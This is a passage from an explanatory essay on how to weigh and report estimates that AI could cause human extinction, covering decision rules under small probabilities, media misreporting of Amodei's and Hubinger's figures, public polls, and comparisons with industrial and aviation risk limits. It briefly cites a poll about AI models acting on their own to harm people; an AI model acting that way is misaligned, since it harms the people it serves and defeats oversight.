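Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so their gains and losses can average out even if one person's don't. That reply works fairly well for donations to separate projects but badly for extinction, because everyone shares the result and there are no later gambles to make up for it.

Monton's rule needs a threshold. In the 18th century, the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. Any figure is somewhat arbitrary, and the result of applying a simple threshold also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose there are 1,000 separate ways for AI to cause extinction, each with a probability of one in 100,000. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each would ignore them all, even though the total risk is about 1 percent. Cibinel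 (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, points out that in some lotteries every outcome is improbable, yet none should be ignored.

Beckstead and Thomas improve the rule by applying it only to the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, up to some small total probability, and using those outcomes to break ties. This avoids the error with the 1,000 routes, because extinction counts as a single very bad outcome with a 1 percent probability. But the revised rule still makes one extra life just above the threshold more important than 10^80 lives just below it.

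### Where 25 percent, 1 percent and one in a billion fall

A 25 percent chance is the chance of tossing two heads in a row. A 1 percent chance is slightly more than the chance of tossing seven in a row, and a one-in-a-billion chance is about the chance of tossing 30. Buffon would have ignored a one-in-a-billion chance, but 1 percent is 100 times his threshold of 1 in 10,000, and 25 percent is 2,500 times it.

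Concern about a 25 percent chance of extinction therefore doesn't depend on fanaticism. It doesn't depend on future people either, since the expected deaths among people now alive already run into billions. Someone who cared only about their own family and ignored every risk below one in 10,000 would still have good reason to object to a 25 percent risk, or even a 1 percent risk. At one in a billion, the expected toll among people now alive is about eight, which would justify some cheap precautions but not a transformation of the economy. The toll rises to ten million if Balfour's ten quadrillion future people count, and it is only in this case that the argument depends mainly on astronomical numbers.

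Even if the risk of extinction is 25 percent, one person's chance of changing the outcome may be very small. Suppose ten million people could together lower the risk from 25 to 24 percent. On average, each person would lower it by one in a billion. If they all ignored their own contributions because they were so small, the risk would stay at 25 percent. The EA Forum page compares such causes to voting, which most people don't think of as falling for Pascal's mugging. A *Summary* of Kosonen's work on the far future calls the argument for ignoring such small contributions the "No Difference Argument", which she rejects.

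This mistake comes from applying the threshold to the chance that one's own action is decisive. If the threshold applies instead to the probability of extinction, 25 percent is far too high to ignore, so a fall to 24.9999999 percent still counts. The distinction matters less for a government, because a law or treaty might change the risk by a noticeable amount.

### How doubt about an argument limits a low estimate

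People sometimes give disaster a very low probability because an argument seems to show that it is nearly impossible. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances, such as the chance of winning a fair lottery, from low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world works. Estimates of extinction from AI are credences, and a very low estimate may rest on an argument that is wrong.

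Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out the consequences in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with particular attention to fears that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth. The total risk is

(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million. A reader is 95 percent sure that the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 1 percent if it weren't. The total is

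0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 0.05 percent. This is 500 times the argument's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Making the argument's conclusion even more reassuring would hardly help. If it put the risk at zero, the total would still be 0.05 percent. To bring the total down to about two in a million, the reader would have to be 99.99 percent sure of the argument.

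Experts have made large mistakes even in well-understood subjects. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of about six megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that most of the lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Given such mistakes, 99.99 percent confidence in an argument about future AI would be hard to justify.

The calculation doesn't rule out every low estimate, because the 1 percent also needs to be justified. The failure of an argument for safety isn't evidence of danger, so the reader has to return to whatever they would have believed without the argument. Bostrom's mugger makes a similar point when he reminds Pascal that "we are all fallible". Pascal can agree and still keep his wallet, because even without an argument against magical muggers, he would have little reason to expect a fortune from this one. Most people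 who have studied the question of extinction from AI would return to a much higher probability.

Doubt about an argument can lower high estimates too. If someone is 60 percent sure of an argument for a 25 percent risk, and would put the risk at 5 percent if the argument were wrong, their overall estimate is 0.60 × 25 + 0.40 × 5, or 17 percent.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion and imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the standard theory. Both can make a precaution more attractive than its expected value alone would, even at ordinary probabilities.

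The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory in which people may care more about the worse outcomes of a gamble than their probabilities alone would justify. For a gamble with one good and one bad outcome, its value is

value of bad outcome + r(p) × (value of good outcome − value of bad outcome),

where p is the probability of the good outcome and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) equals p, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p².

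A good future with a 75 percent chance then has a weight of 0.75², or 0.56, and a bad one with a 25 percent chance has the remaining 0.44. The person still believes the bad outcome has a 25 percent chance, but gives it more influence on their decision. If the good future is worth 100 and the bad one nothing, the gamble is worth 56 to them instead of 75, so they would prefer a guaranteed 60.

At a risk of 0.1 percent, the good outcome has a weight of 0.999², or about 99.8 percent, which leaves about 0.2 percent for the bad one. Squaring at most doubles the weight of a bad outcome, so it can't turn a negligible risk into an overwhelming one. It doesn't rule out fanaticism either, because, as Beckstead and Thomas note, a large enough payoff can still make up for any positive weight, however small. Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion would become one in 10^32, and the mugger would then promise more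 than 10^32 happy days.

Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value consistently if they thought about the whole series of choices they face. This is a good reason not to be too cautious about each of many small gambles, but it is less persuasive for a gamble that could end the series.

### When the probability itself is unclear

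Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, described a different kind of caution in 1961. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn both when they would win a prize for drawing red and when they would win the same prize for drawing black.

No single set of probabilities can explain both choices. Preferring the first urn when betting on red suggests that people think red has less than a 50 percent chance in the second urn, and preferring it when betting on black suggests they think the same about black. But the two chances must add up to 100 percent. These people seem to dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

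Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this attitude into a rule in 1989. A person considers a range of probabilities, works out each option's expected value under the probability least favourable to it, and chooses the option with the highest result. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is between 5 and 50 percent would judge an unprotected future as if the risk were 50 percent. Someone whose best guess is 0.1 percent, but who can't rule out 2 percent, would act on 2 percent. That is twenty times their best guess, so it matters a great deal who sets the top of the range and how.

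Under this rule, unreliable estimates are a reason for more caution, the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from them. But the rule also applies to precautions. If nobody knows how many people would die because a pause delayed new medicines, an ambiguity-averse person must also judge the pause by the worst plausible number.

### Precautionary rules

Precautionary rules can work without probabilities. The best known is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. People who always followed it would never cross the road. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits it to cases where people lack reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum they can guarantee, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. The threat must also be realistic, which rules out Pascal's mugger.

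AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Extinction is unacceptable to almost everyone, and the probabilities are unreliable. But people who expect AI to cure ageing or end poverty care a great deal about the gains, so Gardiner's rule wouldn't require them to avoid the gamble. The rule is also unnecessary if the 25 percent estimate is reliable, because people could then weigh the risk directly.

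The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a general precautionary principle is paralysing, because precautions create dangers too. A ban on AI, for example, could leave people without the means to stop a pandemic. If every option might end in catastrophe, a rule against risking catastrophe forbids them all. Sunstein prefers a narrower principle for potential catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can state. He would give special attention to avoiding the worst outcomes, but also consider the costs and dangers of doing so. This is more practical, but deciding which of two possible catastrophes deserves more attention seems to require at least a rough idea of how likely each is.

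### What the rules advise at 25 percent and at 0.1 percent

Suppose a measure would eliminate the risk of extinction at a certain cost and without creating new dangers. The table gives the highest cost worth paying under each rule, as a share of the loss that extinction would bring. The ambiguity-averse person uses the ranges above, with upper limits of 50 and 2 percent.

| Rule | If the estimate is 25% | If the estimate is 0.1% |
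|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 25% | 0.1% |
| Expected value, ignoring risks below one in 10,000 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Risk-weighted, with squared probabilities | 44% | 0.2% |
| Ambiguity aversion | 50% | 2% |
| Maximin, if Gardiner's conditions hold | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

At 25 percent, every rule justifies paying at least a quarter of the loss, and the highest amount is only four times the lowest. People who disagree about decision theory can therefore agree on a wide range of precautions. At 0.1 percent, the highest amount is almost 1,000 times the lowest, so whether a precaution is justified can depend on the rule. The threshold makes no difference at either estimate because it applies only below one in 10,000, where a person using it would pay nothing.

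Real measures usually lower a risk without removing it, which completely changes the advice in the last row. If a safety test cut the chance of extinction from 25 to 1 percent, the first four rules would justify spending a lot on it. Under strict maximin the test would be worth nothing, because the worst possible outcome would still be extinction, plus the cost of the test.

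## How the public hears the number

Rules for making decisions under risk start from a probability, but most people get that probability from a post or a headline. By then, somebody may have replaced the number with words or changed the event or date it refers to.

### What people understand by "likely" and "could"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the report, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the planner, whose staff had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind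 when they agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent.

Kent drew up a chart that gave each expression a number. "Almost certain" meant about 93 percent, "probable" about 75, and "probably not" about 30. If analysts wrote that Fidel Castro was "unlikely" to try to shoot down an American spy plane, they meant there was about a 25 percent chance he would. A 25 percent chance of human extinction is "unlikely" in this sense. But Kent noted that even a 30 percent chance of something important is highly significant, and that a writer who calls it "unlikely" will probably sound much more dismissive than intended.

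In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials to give percentages for 41 expressions. The table shows some of the analysts' answers.

| Expression | Most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
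| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

The analysts mostly agreed on what "likely" and "unlikely" meant, but their answers for "serious possibility" ranged from about 25 to 95 percent. They also largely disagreed about "could", which matters because warnings about AI often use the word. Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and gave a number in the next sentence, but Coxon's post used "could" without a number.

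Members of the public have even more trouble than analysts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, defines its phrases numerically. "Virtually certain", for example, means a probability above 99 percent. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how people understood such phrases, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, the study covered 10,000 people, and only 27 percent interpreted the phrases as the IPCC does. People tended to read high probabilities as lower than the IPCC meant and low ones as higher. If the same happens with AI, someone who calls extinction "very unlikely" may leave listeners more worried than intended.

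Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print a range beside the word, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". When Budescu and colleagues added the numbers, the share of people who understood the phrases correctly rose only to 40 percent. One of the researchers said that people's opinions affect how they interpret what they read, and opinions about AI are at least as strong as those about climate change.

### Percentages, frequencies and comparisons

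"25 percent" is clearer than "unlikely", and people can use it in calculations. But a percentage doesn't show what it is a percentage of. A hurried reader could take "a 25 percent chance that AI kills everyone" to mean that AI will kill a quarter of the population. The expected number of deaths is about 2 billion either way, but if only a quarter die, 6 billion people survive and humanity can recover.

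Saying "one in four possible futures" makes this mistake less likely, because the listener can picture the other three. Kent also gave the odds as "one in four" to make sure readers understood what "unlikely" meant. The drawback is that people often use this form for things they have counted, such as the one in four patients who had a side effect, and nobody has counted futures. The form can also change the estimate. For example, people who answered "1 in X" gave far lower probabilities than people who answered in percentages.

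Amodei also gave a 75 percent chance that things go "really, really well", so a reporter could truthfully have written that he expects AI to turn out very well. TechRadar and Windows Central both put the 25 percent in their headlines instead. Reporting either figure without the other gives a misleading impression of what he said.

Comparisons help people imagine a probability, but they often suggest other things too. Flipping two heads in a row is a good comparison for 25 percent because it conveys only the odds. An aircraft with a 25 percent chance of crashing also suggests that passengers can refuse to board and that safe aircraft are available, and neither is obviously true of AI. Planes also fly every day, so a 25 percent chance of crashing on each flight would soon destroy the fleet, whereas an estimate like Hubinger's covers a decade.

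Axios used a more careful version, asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. This matches Hubinger's position fairly well, because his warning was also about future systems. But a passenger who heard this before takeoff would probably start worrying about her own plane.

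Axios contrasted AI researchers, for whom 10 percent can be shorthand for deep uncertainty, with the public, who hear a safety alarm. Almost nobody would accept a 10 percent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. People outside AI companies may also trust the number too much because they assume it comes from tests, as an aircraft engineer's estimate would.

But the alarm itself is reasonable. If Boeing couldn't rule out a one in ten chance of disaster because nobody understood its new engines, passengers would have just as good a reason not to fly. Hubinger also meant more than "shorthand for uncertainty", because he wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone.

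### How reports changed the estimates

When people misreported Amodei's estimate, they most often changed the event it referred to. Amodei had not mentioned extinction when he gave the 25 percent. In September 2026 Axios quoted his "really, really badly" correctly, but listed him among influential people who had supposedly echoed Hubinger's position for years. That position was about human extinction, so readers would naturally think the 25 percent was too. Shendruk made the change explicit by defining p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction and then listing Amodei at 10 to 25 percent.

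Other writers turned a possibility into a prediction. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* states in its headline that most Americans think AI "will destroy humanity one day". Most people in the poll had called this "somewhat" or "very" likely, which is weaker than saying that it will happen, and only 20 percent had chosen "very".

Deadlines also changed. Shendruk accurately quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade", which runs until 2036, but then restated it as a chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030". Perhaps Shendruk confused this with Coxon's similar-sounding "by the end of the decade". The difference is large, because if a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4 percentage points would fall in the first four.

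Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language article from a Russian state outlet, kept the ten-year timeframe but gave the chance as 10 percent and attributed the estimate to two Anthropic employees. Hubinger had said the chance was more than 10 percent and had presented this as a personal view ("I personally think").

Describing such numbers as measurements is wrong. Axios wrote that leading researchers "routinely debate and calculate the risk of human extinction". Carlsmith did calculate his estimate, but neither Hubinger nor Amodei presented a calculation with his. Shendruk's description, "a hunch with a percent sign", is closer to what Hubinger and Amodei offered, but it is unfair to people who have published the steps of their reasoning.

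### What people tell pollsters

Polls about extinction have produced very different results. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed American adults in October 2025. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a summer 2026 poll by the magazine The Argument. The London firm Public First conducted a third poll for POLITICO on 13 to 15 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's resignation. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported it that month in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

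| Poll | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | "Somewhat" or "very" likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Public First, September 2026 | The same adults | "Almost certain" that it will | 17% |

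A newspaper could use these polls to report that 17, 27, 53 or 63 percent of Americans expect AI to end humanity. The questions differ too much to tell which figure is closest to what Americans believe, and the YouGov results are a reason to read all of them cautiously.

YouGov asked how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20 percent answered "very likely", 34 percent "somewhat likely", 32 percent "not very likely" and 14 percent "not likely at all". The question set no deadline, so someone who expected this to happen in 5,000 years could answer "very likely". It also didn't offer "not sure" as an answer, which 13 percent chose when the same survey asked whether AI would be good or bad for humanity.

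Between 53 and 64 percent called each of the five predictions likely, although some of the predictions are hard to reconcile. For example, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. These add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of the sample called both likely. Similarly, 53 percent thought AI would probably destroy humanity, but only 47 percent expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative, so at least 6 percent believed the first without the second. Some people apparently agreed with each statement without comparing it with their other answers.

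The Public First poll has a different problem, which is that a "moderate" risk of human extinction has no agreed meaning. One person might use the word for a 40 percent chance and another for 2 percent, because 2 percent is a lot for something so terrible. Besides the 17 percent who said "almost certain", 20 percent saw a "significant" risk and 26 percent a "moderate" one. Sputnik adds that 15 percent saw a small risk and 7 percent none. Only the "almost certain" group clearly thought extinction was more likely than not.

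The respondents had judged the size of a risk, and people can think there is a moderate risk of a flood, for example, without being terrified of one. But some headlines reported the judgement as an emotion. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) described it as fear, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described it as terror.

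About half of the people Public First polled thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity really believe it, while 26 percent thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. Seventy percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk.

The 53 and 63 percent figures can't establish whether the events of September made people more worried, because the polls asked different questions. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites both figures and then claims that worry rose. But the 63 percent includes everyone who saw a moderate risk, and many of those people might have told YouGov that extinction was "not very likely". To measure a change in opinion, a pollster would have to ask the same question twice.

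Two other September polls asked about worry directly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Harming people covers far more than extinction, so we can't infer much about p(doom) from this result. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In a YouGov survey, 41 percent were concerned about any technology ending the human race. AI is a technology, so the YouGov figure should be at least as high if the two questions measured the same thing. Asking specifically about AI, and about a "potential threat", seems to have brought out more concern.

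### Agreeing with a statement and holding a probability

Someone who has thought carefully about the probability of extinction can say what event they mean and by what date, and explain why their estimate isn't half or twice as large. A person who ticks "somewhat likely" in an online survey may never have considered the question before and may not think about it again.

One way to tell the difference is to look at how people rank AI against other issues. In the poll by The Argument, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but 25 percent thought so and didn't rank AI among their two most important issues. That leaves about 2 percent who did, or roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely. Among all voters, 6 percent ranked AI in their top two, or about one in 17. So voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly any more likely to treat it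 as a political priority. Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because someone can care about AI and still put healthcare and the cost of living first.

SmarterArticles also cites behaviour, in the form of a February 2026 march by about 300 people past the London offices of AI companies. The organisers called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. This is weaker evidence, because people may stay at home when they think a protest won't achieve anything. The march also took place in another country, months before the September warnings.

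Loosely held opinions can still become important. Jain compares AI with the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. If an AI disaster made the danger feel real, people who now just tick "somewhat likely" on a survey might start voting on the issue.

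### Before and after a public event at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) shows how easily some people's estimates move. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard in March 2026. He gave a talk of about 13 minutes, had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, but there was no opposing speaker.

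About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, each with a description, such as "possible but unlikely" for 20 to 40 percent. Amodei's 25 percent would fall in that range.

The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The median could move only from one range to the next, so a small shift in the answers could look like a large one. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range.

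Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them. Newcomers also became much more confident in their answers after hearing about an hour of argument centred on one side's case. Kestin and Soares interpret the rise in confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. It could equally be the result of good public speaking, and an equally persuasive sceptic might have led the same people to lower their estimates.

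The study had no comparison group, and its audience was already far more worried than most AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question was 5 percent. The study therefore can't show what the wider public would think after hearing the arguments. But it suggests that a newcomer's first answer is often provisional, even when given as a percentage.

### A model sentence for a 25 percent estimate

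An accurate report keeps the speaker's description of the event and makes clear that the number is a personal estimate. If the speaker left out the deadline, the reporter should say so, and not supply one. For Amodei's answer, that takes one rather long sentence:

When asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". He did not say by when, or how much of the 25 percent was human extinction.

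## Whether a risk of this size warrants public concern

A person who hears an accurate report of a 25 percent estimate still has to decide how to respond. "Concern" can mean fear, attention, support for precautions or support for halting AI development. Each response needs a different justification, so people may disagree about whether the public should be concerned only because they have different responses in mind.

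### What each kind of concern requires

Attention is the easiest response to justify because it demands so little of people. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms, for example, check many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one would be far worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that anyone who wants to dismiss extinction risk needs a very strong case. That seems right for attention, but opponents of a proposed law don't necessarily need an equally strong case, because a false alarm does much more harm once people have acted on it.

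Fear is reasonable when a danger is large compared with the ones a person already lives with. But unlike attention, which is mostly painless, fear makes a person suffer even if the disaster never comes.

Supporters of a precaution need to show that it would lower the risk by enough to be worth its cost. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), deliberately favours safety in this comparison by requiring companies to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn, mentions a suggested upper limit of ten times the benefit, so a company running a very dangerous plant might have to spend up to £10 for each £1 of benefit.

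A halt needs the most justification. Its supporters have to show that precautions can't make the risk acceptable, and that stopping would lower the total risk rather than just move the work to less careful developers. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) faces a similar problem, because delaying work at one nuclear site can increase the danger at another. It also oversees old waste stores that already exceed its risk limits or soon will. Shutting them down wouldn't remove the waste, so ONR may allow work that temporarily raises the risk to lower it permanently. With AI, most of the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet, so not building them is at least an option.

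### Risk limits in other fields

Regulators have had to decide how much risk is too much for factories, nuclear plants and aircraft. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, divides risks into three bands. It rules out activities in the highest band whatever their benefits, unless they can be made safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep them. Risks in the middle band are tolerable if people benefit from the activity and the operator has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Risks in the lowest band are "broadly acceptable" and usually need no further action.

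| Regulator | Event | Highest tolerable risk | Broadly acceptable risk or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | An activity kills a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| HSE | Work kills a particular worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| HSE | An accident at a major industrial site kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year | None given |
| ONR | A radiation accident kills a particular person outside the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
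| ONR | Radiation accidents at a site kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| FAA | A particular catastrophic failure happens on an airliner | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | None given |

The last row comes from *AC 25.1309-1B*, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) advice to American aircraft makers on how to show that their systems are safe. A "catastrophic" failure is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. No single fault, however improbable, is allowed to cause one. The FAA also says that a calculation alone generally cannot show that a failure is improbable enough, because the inputs are uncertain.

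Most industries stay well below the highest tolerable risk. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, compared with HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000. Gas use in homes and elsewhere killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the public a year.

### The estimates as yearly risks

To compare an estimate for AI with these limits, we have to convert it into a yearly risk. If the total probability is p and the danger is the same in each of n years, the yearly risk is

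1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

A 25 percent chance of extinction by 2100, 74 years away, is equivalent to a constant annual risk of 1 − 0.75^(1/74), or about 0.39 percent. The table treats every estimate as a chance of extinction.

| Estimate | Yearly risk | HSE's band for the public |
|---|---|---|
| 25% within ten years | 2.8%, or 1 in 35 | Unacceptable |
| 10% within ten years (Hubinger's lower bound) | 1.0%, or 1 in 95 | Unacceptable |
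| 25% by 2100 | 0.39%, or 1 in 260 | Unacceptable |
| 3% by 2100 (AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament) | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,400 | Unacceptable |
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters' median in the same tournament) | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 | Tolerable if reduced as far as is reasonably practicable |

The highest band begins at about 0.7 percent by 2100, and the lowest ends at about 0.007 percent, or 1 in 13,500. Someone would therefore have to be more than 99.99 percent sure that AI won't cause extinction this century for the risk to be what HSE calls broadly acceptable. The superforecasters' median is about 50 times that limit, though people often quote it as a reason not to worry.

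The aviation standard gives a similar result. Everyone is exposed to the risk for all of the roughly 8,766 hours in a year, so a 25 percent chance of extinction by 2100 is about 440 in a billion per hour, and the superforecasters' estimate is about six in a billion. The FAA would allow about one in a billion per hour for each catastrophic failure.

According to HSE, the average risk of death from all causes is about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. An extra risk of 1 in 260 a year is large beside that, especially for a young adult, whose other risks are far below the average. An extra risk of 1 in 20,000 a year raises that average by only half a percent. A person who accepts the superforecasters' estimate therefore has little reason to fear for their own life, but still has good reason to want precautions, because everyone else faces the same risk at the same time.

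### Limits of the comparison

HSE and the FAA can draw on accident records, component tests and models that engineers have checked against real failures. Estimates of AI risk are degrees of belief, and many are little more than intuition. But HSE doesn't treat such uncertainty as a reason to ignore a hazard. It applies the precautionary principle when there is good reason to think serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, and nobody can assess the outcomes with enough confidence. A "plausible causal hypothesis" can be reason enough. Regulators then work from credible scenarios instead of a measured probability.

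The limits also apply to single hazards, such as one chemical plant or one kind of aircraft failure, whereas a p(doom) covers every AI company and every route to disaster. An airliner has many possible catastrophic failures, so its total risk can be well above one in a billion per hour. If 100 separate AI projects contributed equally to a 25 percent risk by 2100, each would contribute about 1 in 26,000 a year. Each would fall in the tolerable band, but that would be a poor reason to tolerate the combined risk.

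A p(doom) also may not estimate the chance of death. If only one in five of Amodei's bad futures ends in extinction, and his 25 percent applies to the period up to 2100, the yearly risk of extinction is about 1 in 1,400, which is still in the highest band. The risk is unlikely to be the same every year. Most people who worry about AI think it will be greatest when much more capable systems arrive, so the risk could be within HSE's limits this year and far outside them in 2035.

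In one respect, the comparison is too lenient. A limit on each person's risk is the same whether people die separately or all at once, which is why HSE and ONR have stricter rules for accidents with many deaths. HSE's withdrawn guidance scaled its 50-death limit so that doubling the number of deaths halved the permitted frequency. At that rate, the limit for 8.2 billion deaths would be about 1 in 820 billion a year, and nobody could show that a new technology was that safe. HSE says its 50-death rule may not be valid even for burst dams or crushes at sports stadiums, so extending it to all of humanity is hardly justified.

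Price suggests a less extreme standard. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he regards this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could end humanity. He doesn't say what in AI development would be equivalent to a flight. If it is a year of development, the superforecasters' estimate is about 500 times his limit.

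HSE describes its numbers as guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, so they can't establish that AI development must stop. But under those guidelines, regulators wouldn't consider a 1 in 20,000 yearly risk of death from a factory negligible.

### Chosen and imposed risks

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the benefits of various activities with the number of people they killed. He concluded that people accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits, such as electricity supply.

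Critics objected that people may tolerate risks they would reject if they understood them and had an alternative. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein also studied how people judge hazards, and their work cast doubt on Starr's explanation, as the blog post *Facts and Fears* (2009) describes. Involuntary hazards often have other features that people dislike, such as the potential to kill many people at once, and it is hard to tell which feature matters most. Extinction from AI would be involuntary for nearly everyone and would kill more people at once than any other disaster, so either explanation implies that people would want a strict limit on the risk.

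HSE allows workers, who are paid and can in principle leave, to face ten times the risk that an employer may impose on the public. This is a smaller allowance for choice than Starr's result would suggest. A 25 percent chance of extinction by 2100 is too high even by the standard for workers. Consent matters more for the AI experts' 3 percent estimate, because a yearly risk of 1 in 2,400 would be tolerable for workers but not for the public.

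Axios' *Behind the Curtain* extends the familiar comparison with an unsafe aircraft by asking whether readers would build a plane with odds like Amodei's and let other people board. Building the plane is closer to an AI company's position, but the passengers could still refuse to board, whereas nobody could opt out of extinction.

A rule that nobody may impose any risk without everyone's agreement would prohibit roads and power stations. Societies usually use laws, elections and public consultation to decide which risks to allow. A halt to AI development would also impose risks on people who hadn't agreed to it, such as a patient who dies waiting for a treatment that AI would have found. Lack of consent is therefore a strong argument for giving the public a say in the decision, but it doesn't determine what the public should decide.

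### Distraction from present harms

Many critics say talk of extinction distracts from what AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation and reproducing social biases. The journal *Nature* made this case in a 2023 editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested part of this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated several possible effects of AI.

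On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the 0.12-point increase could easily be due to chance. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

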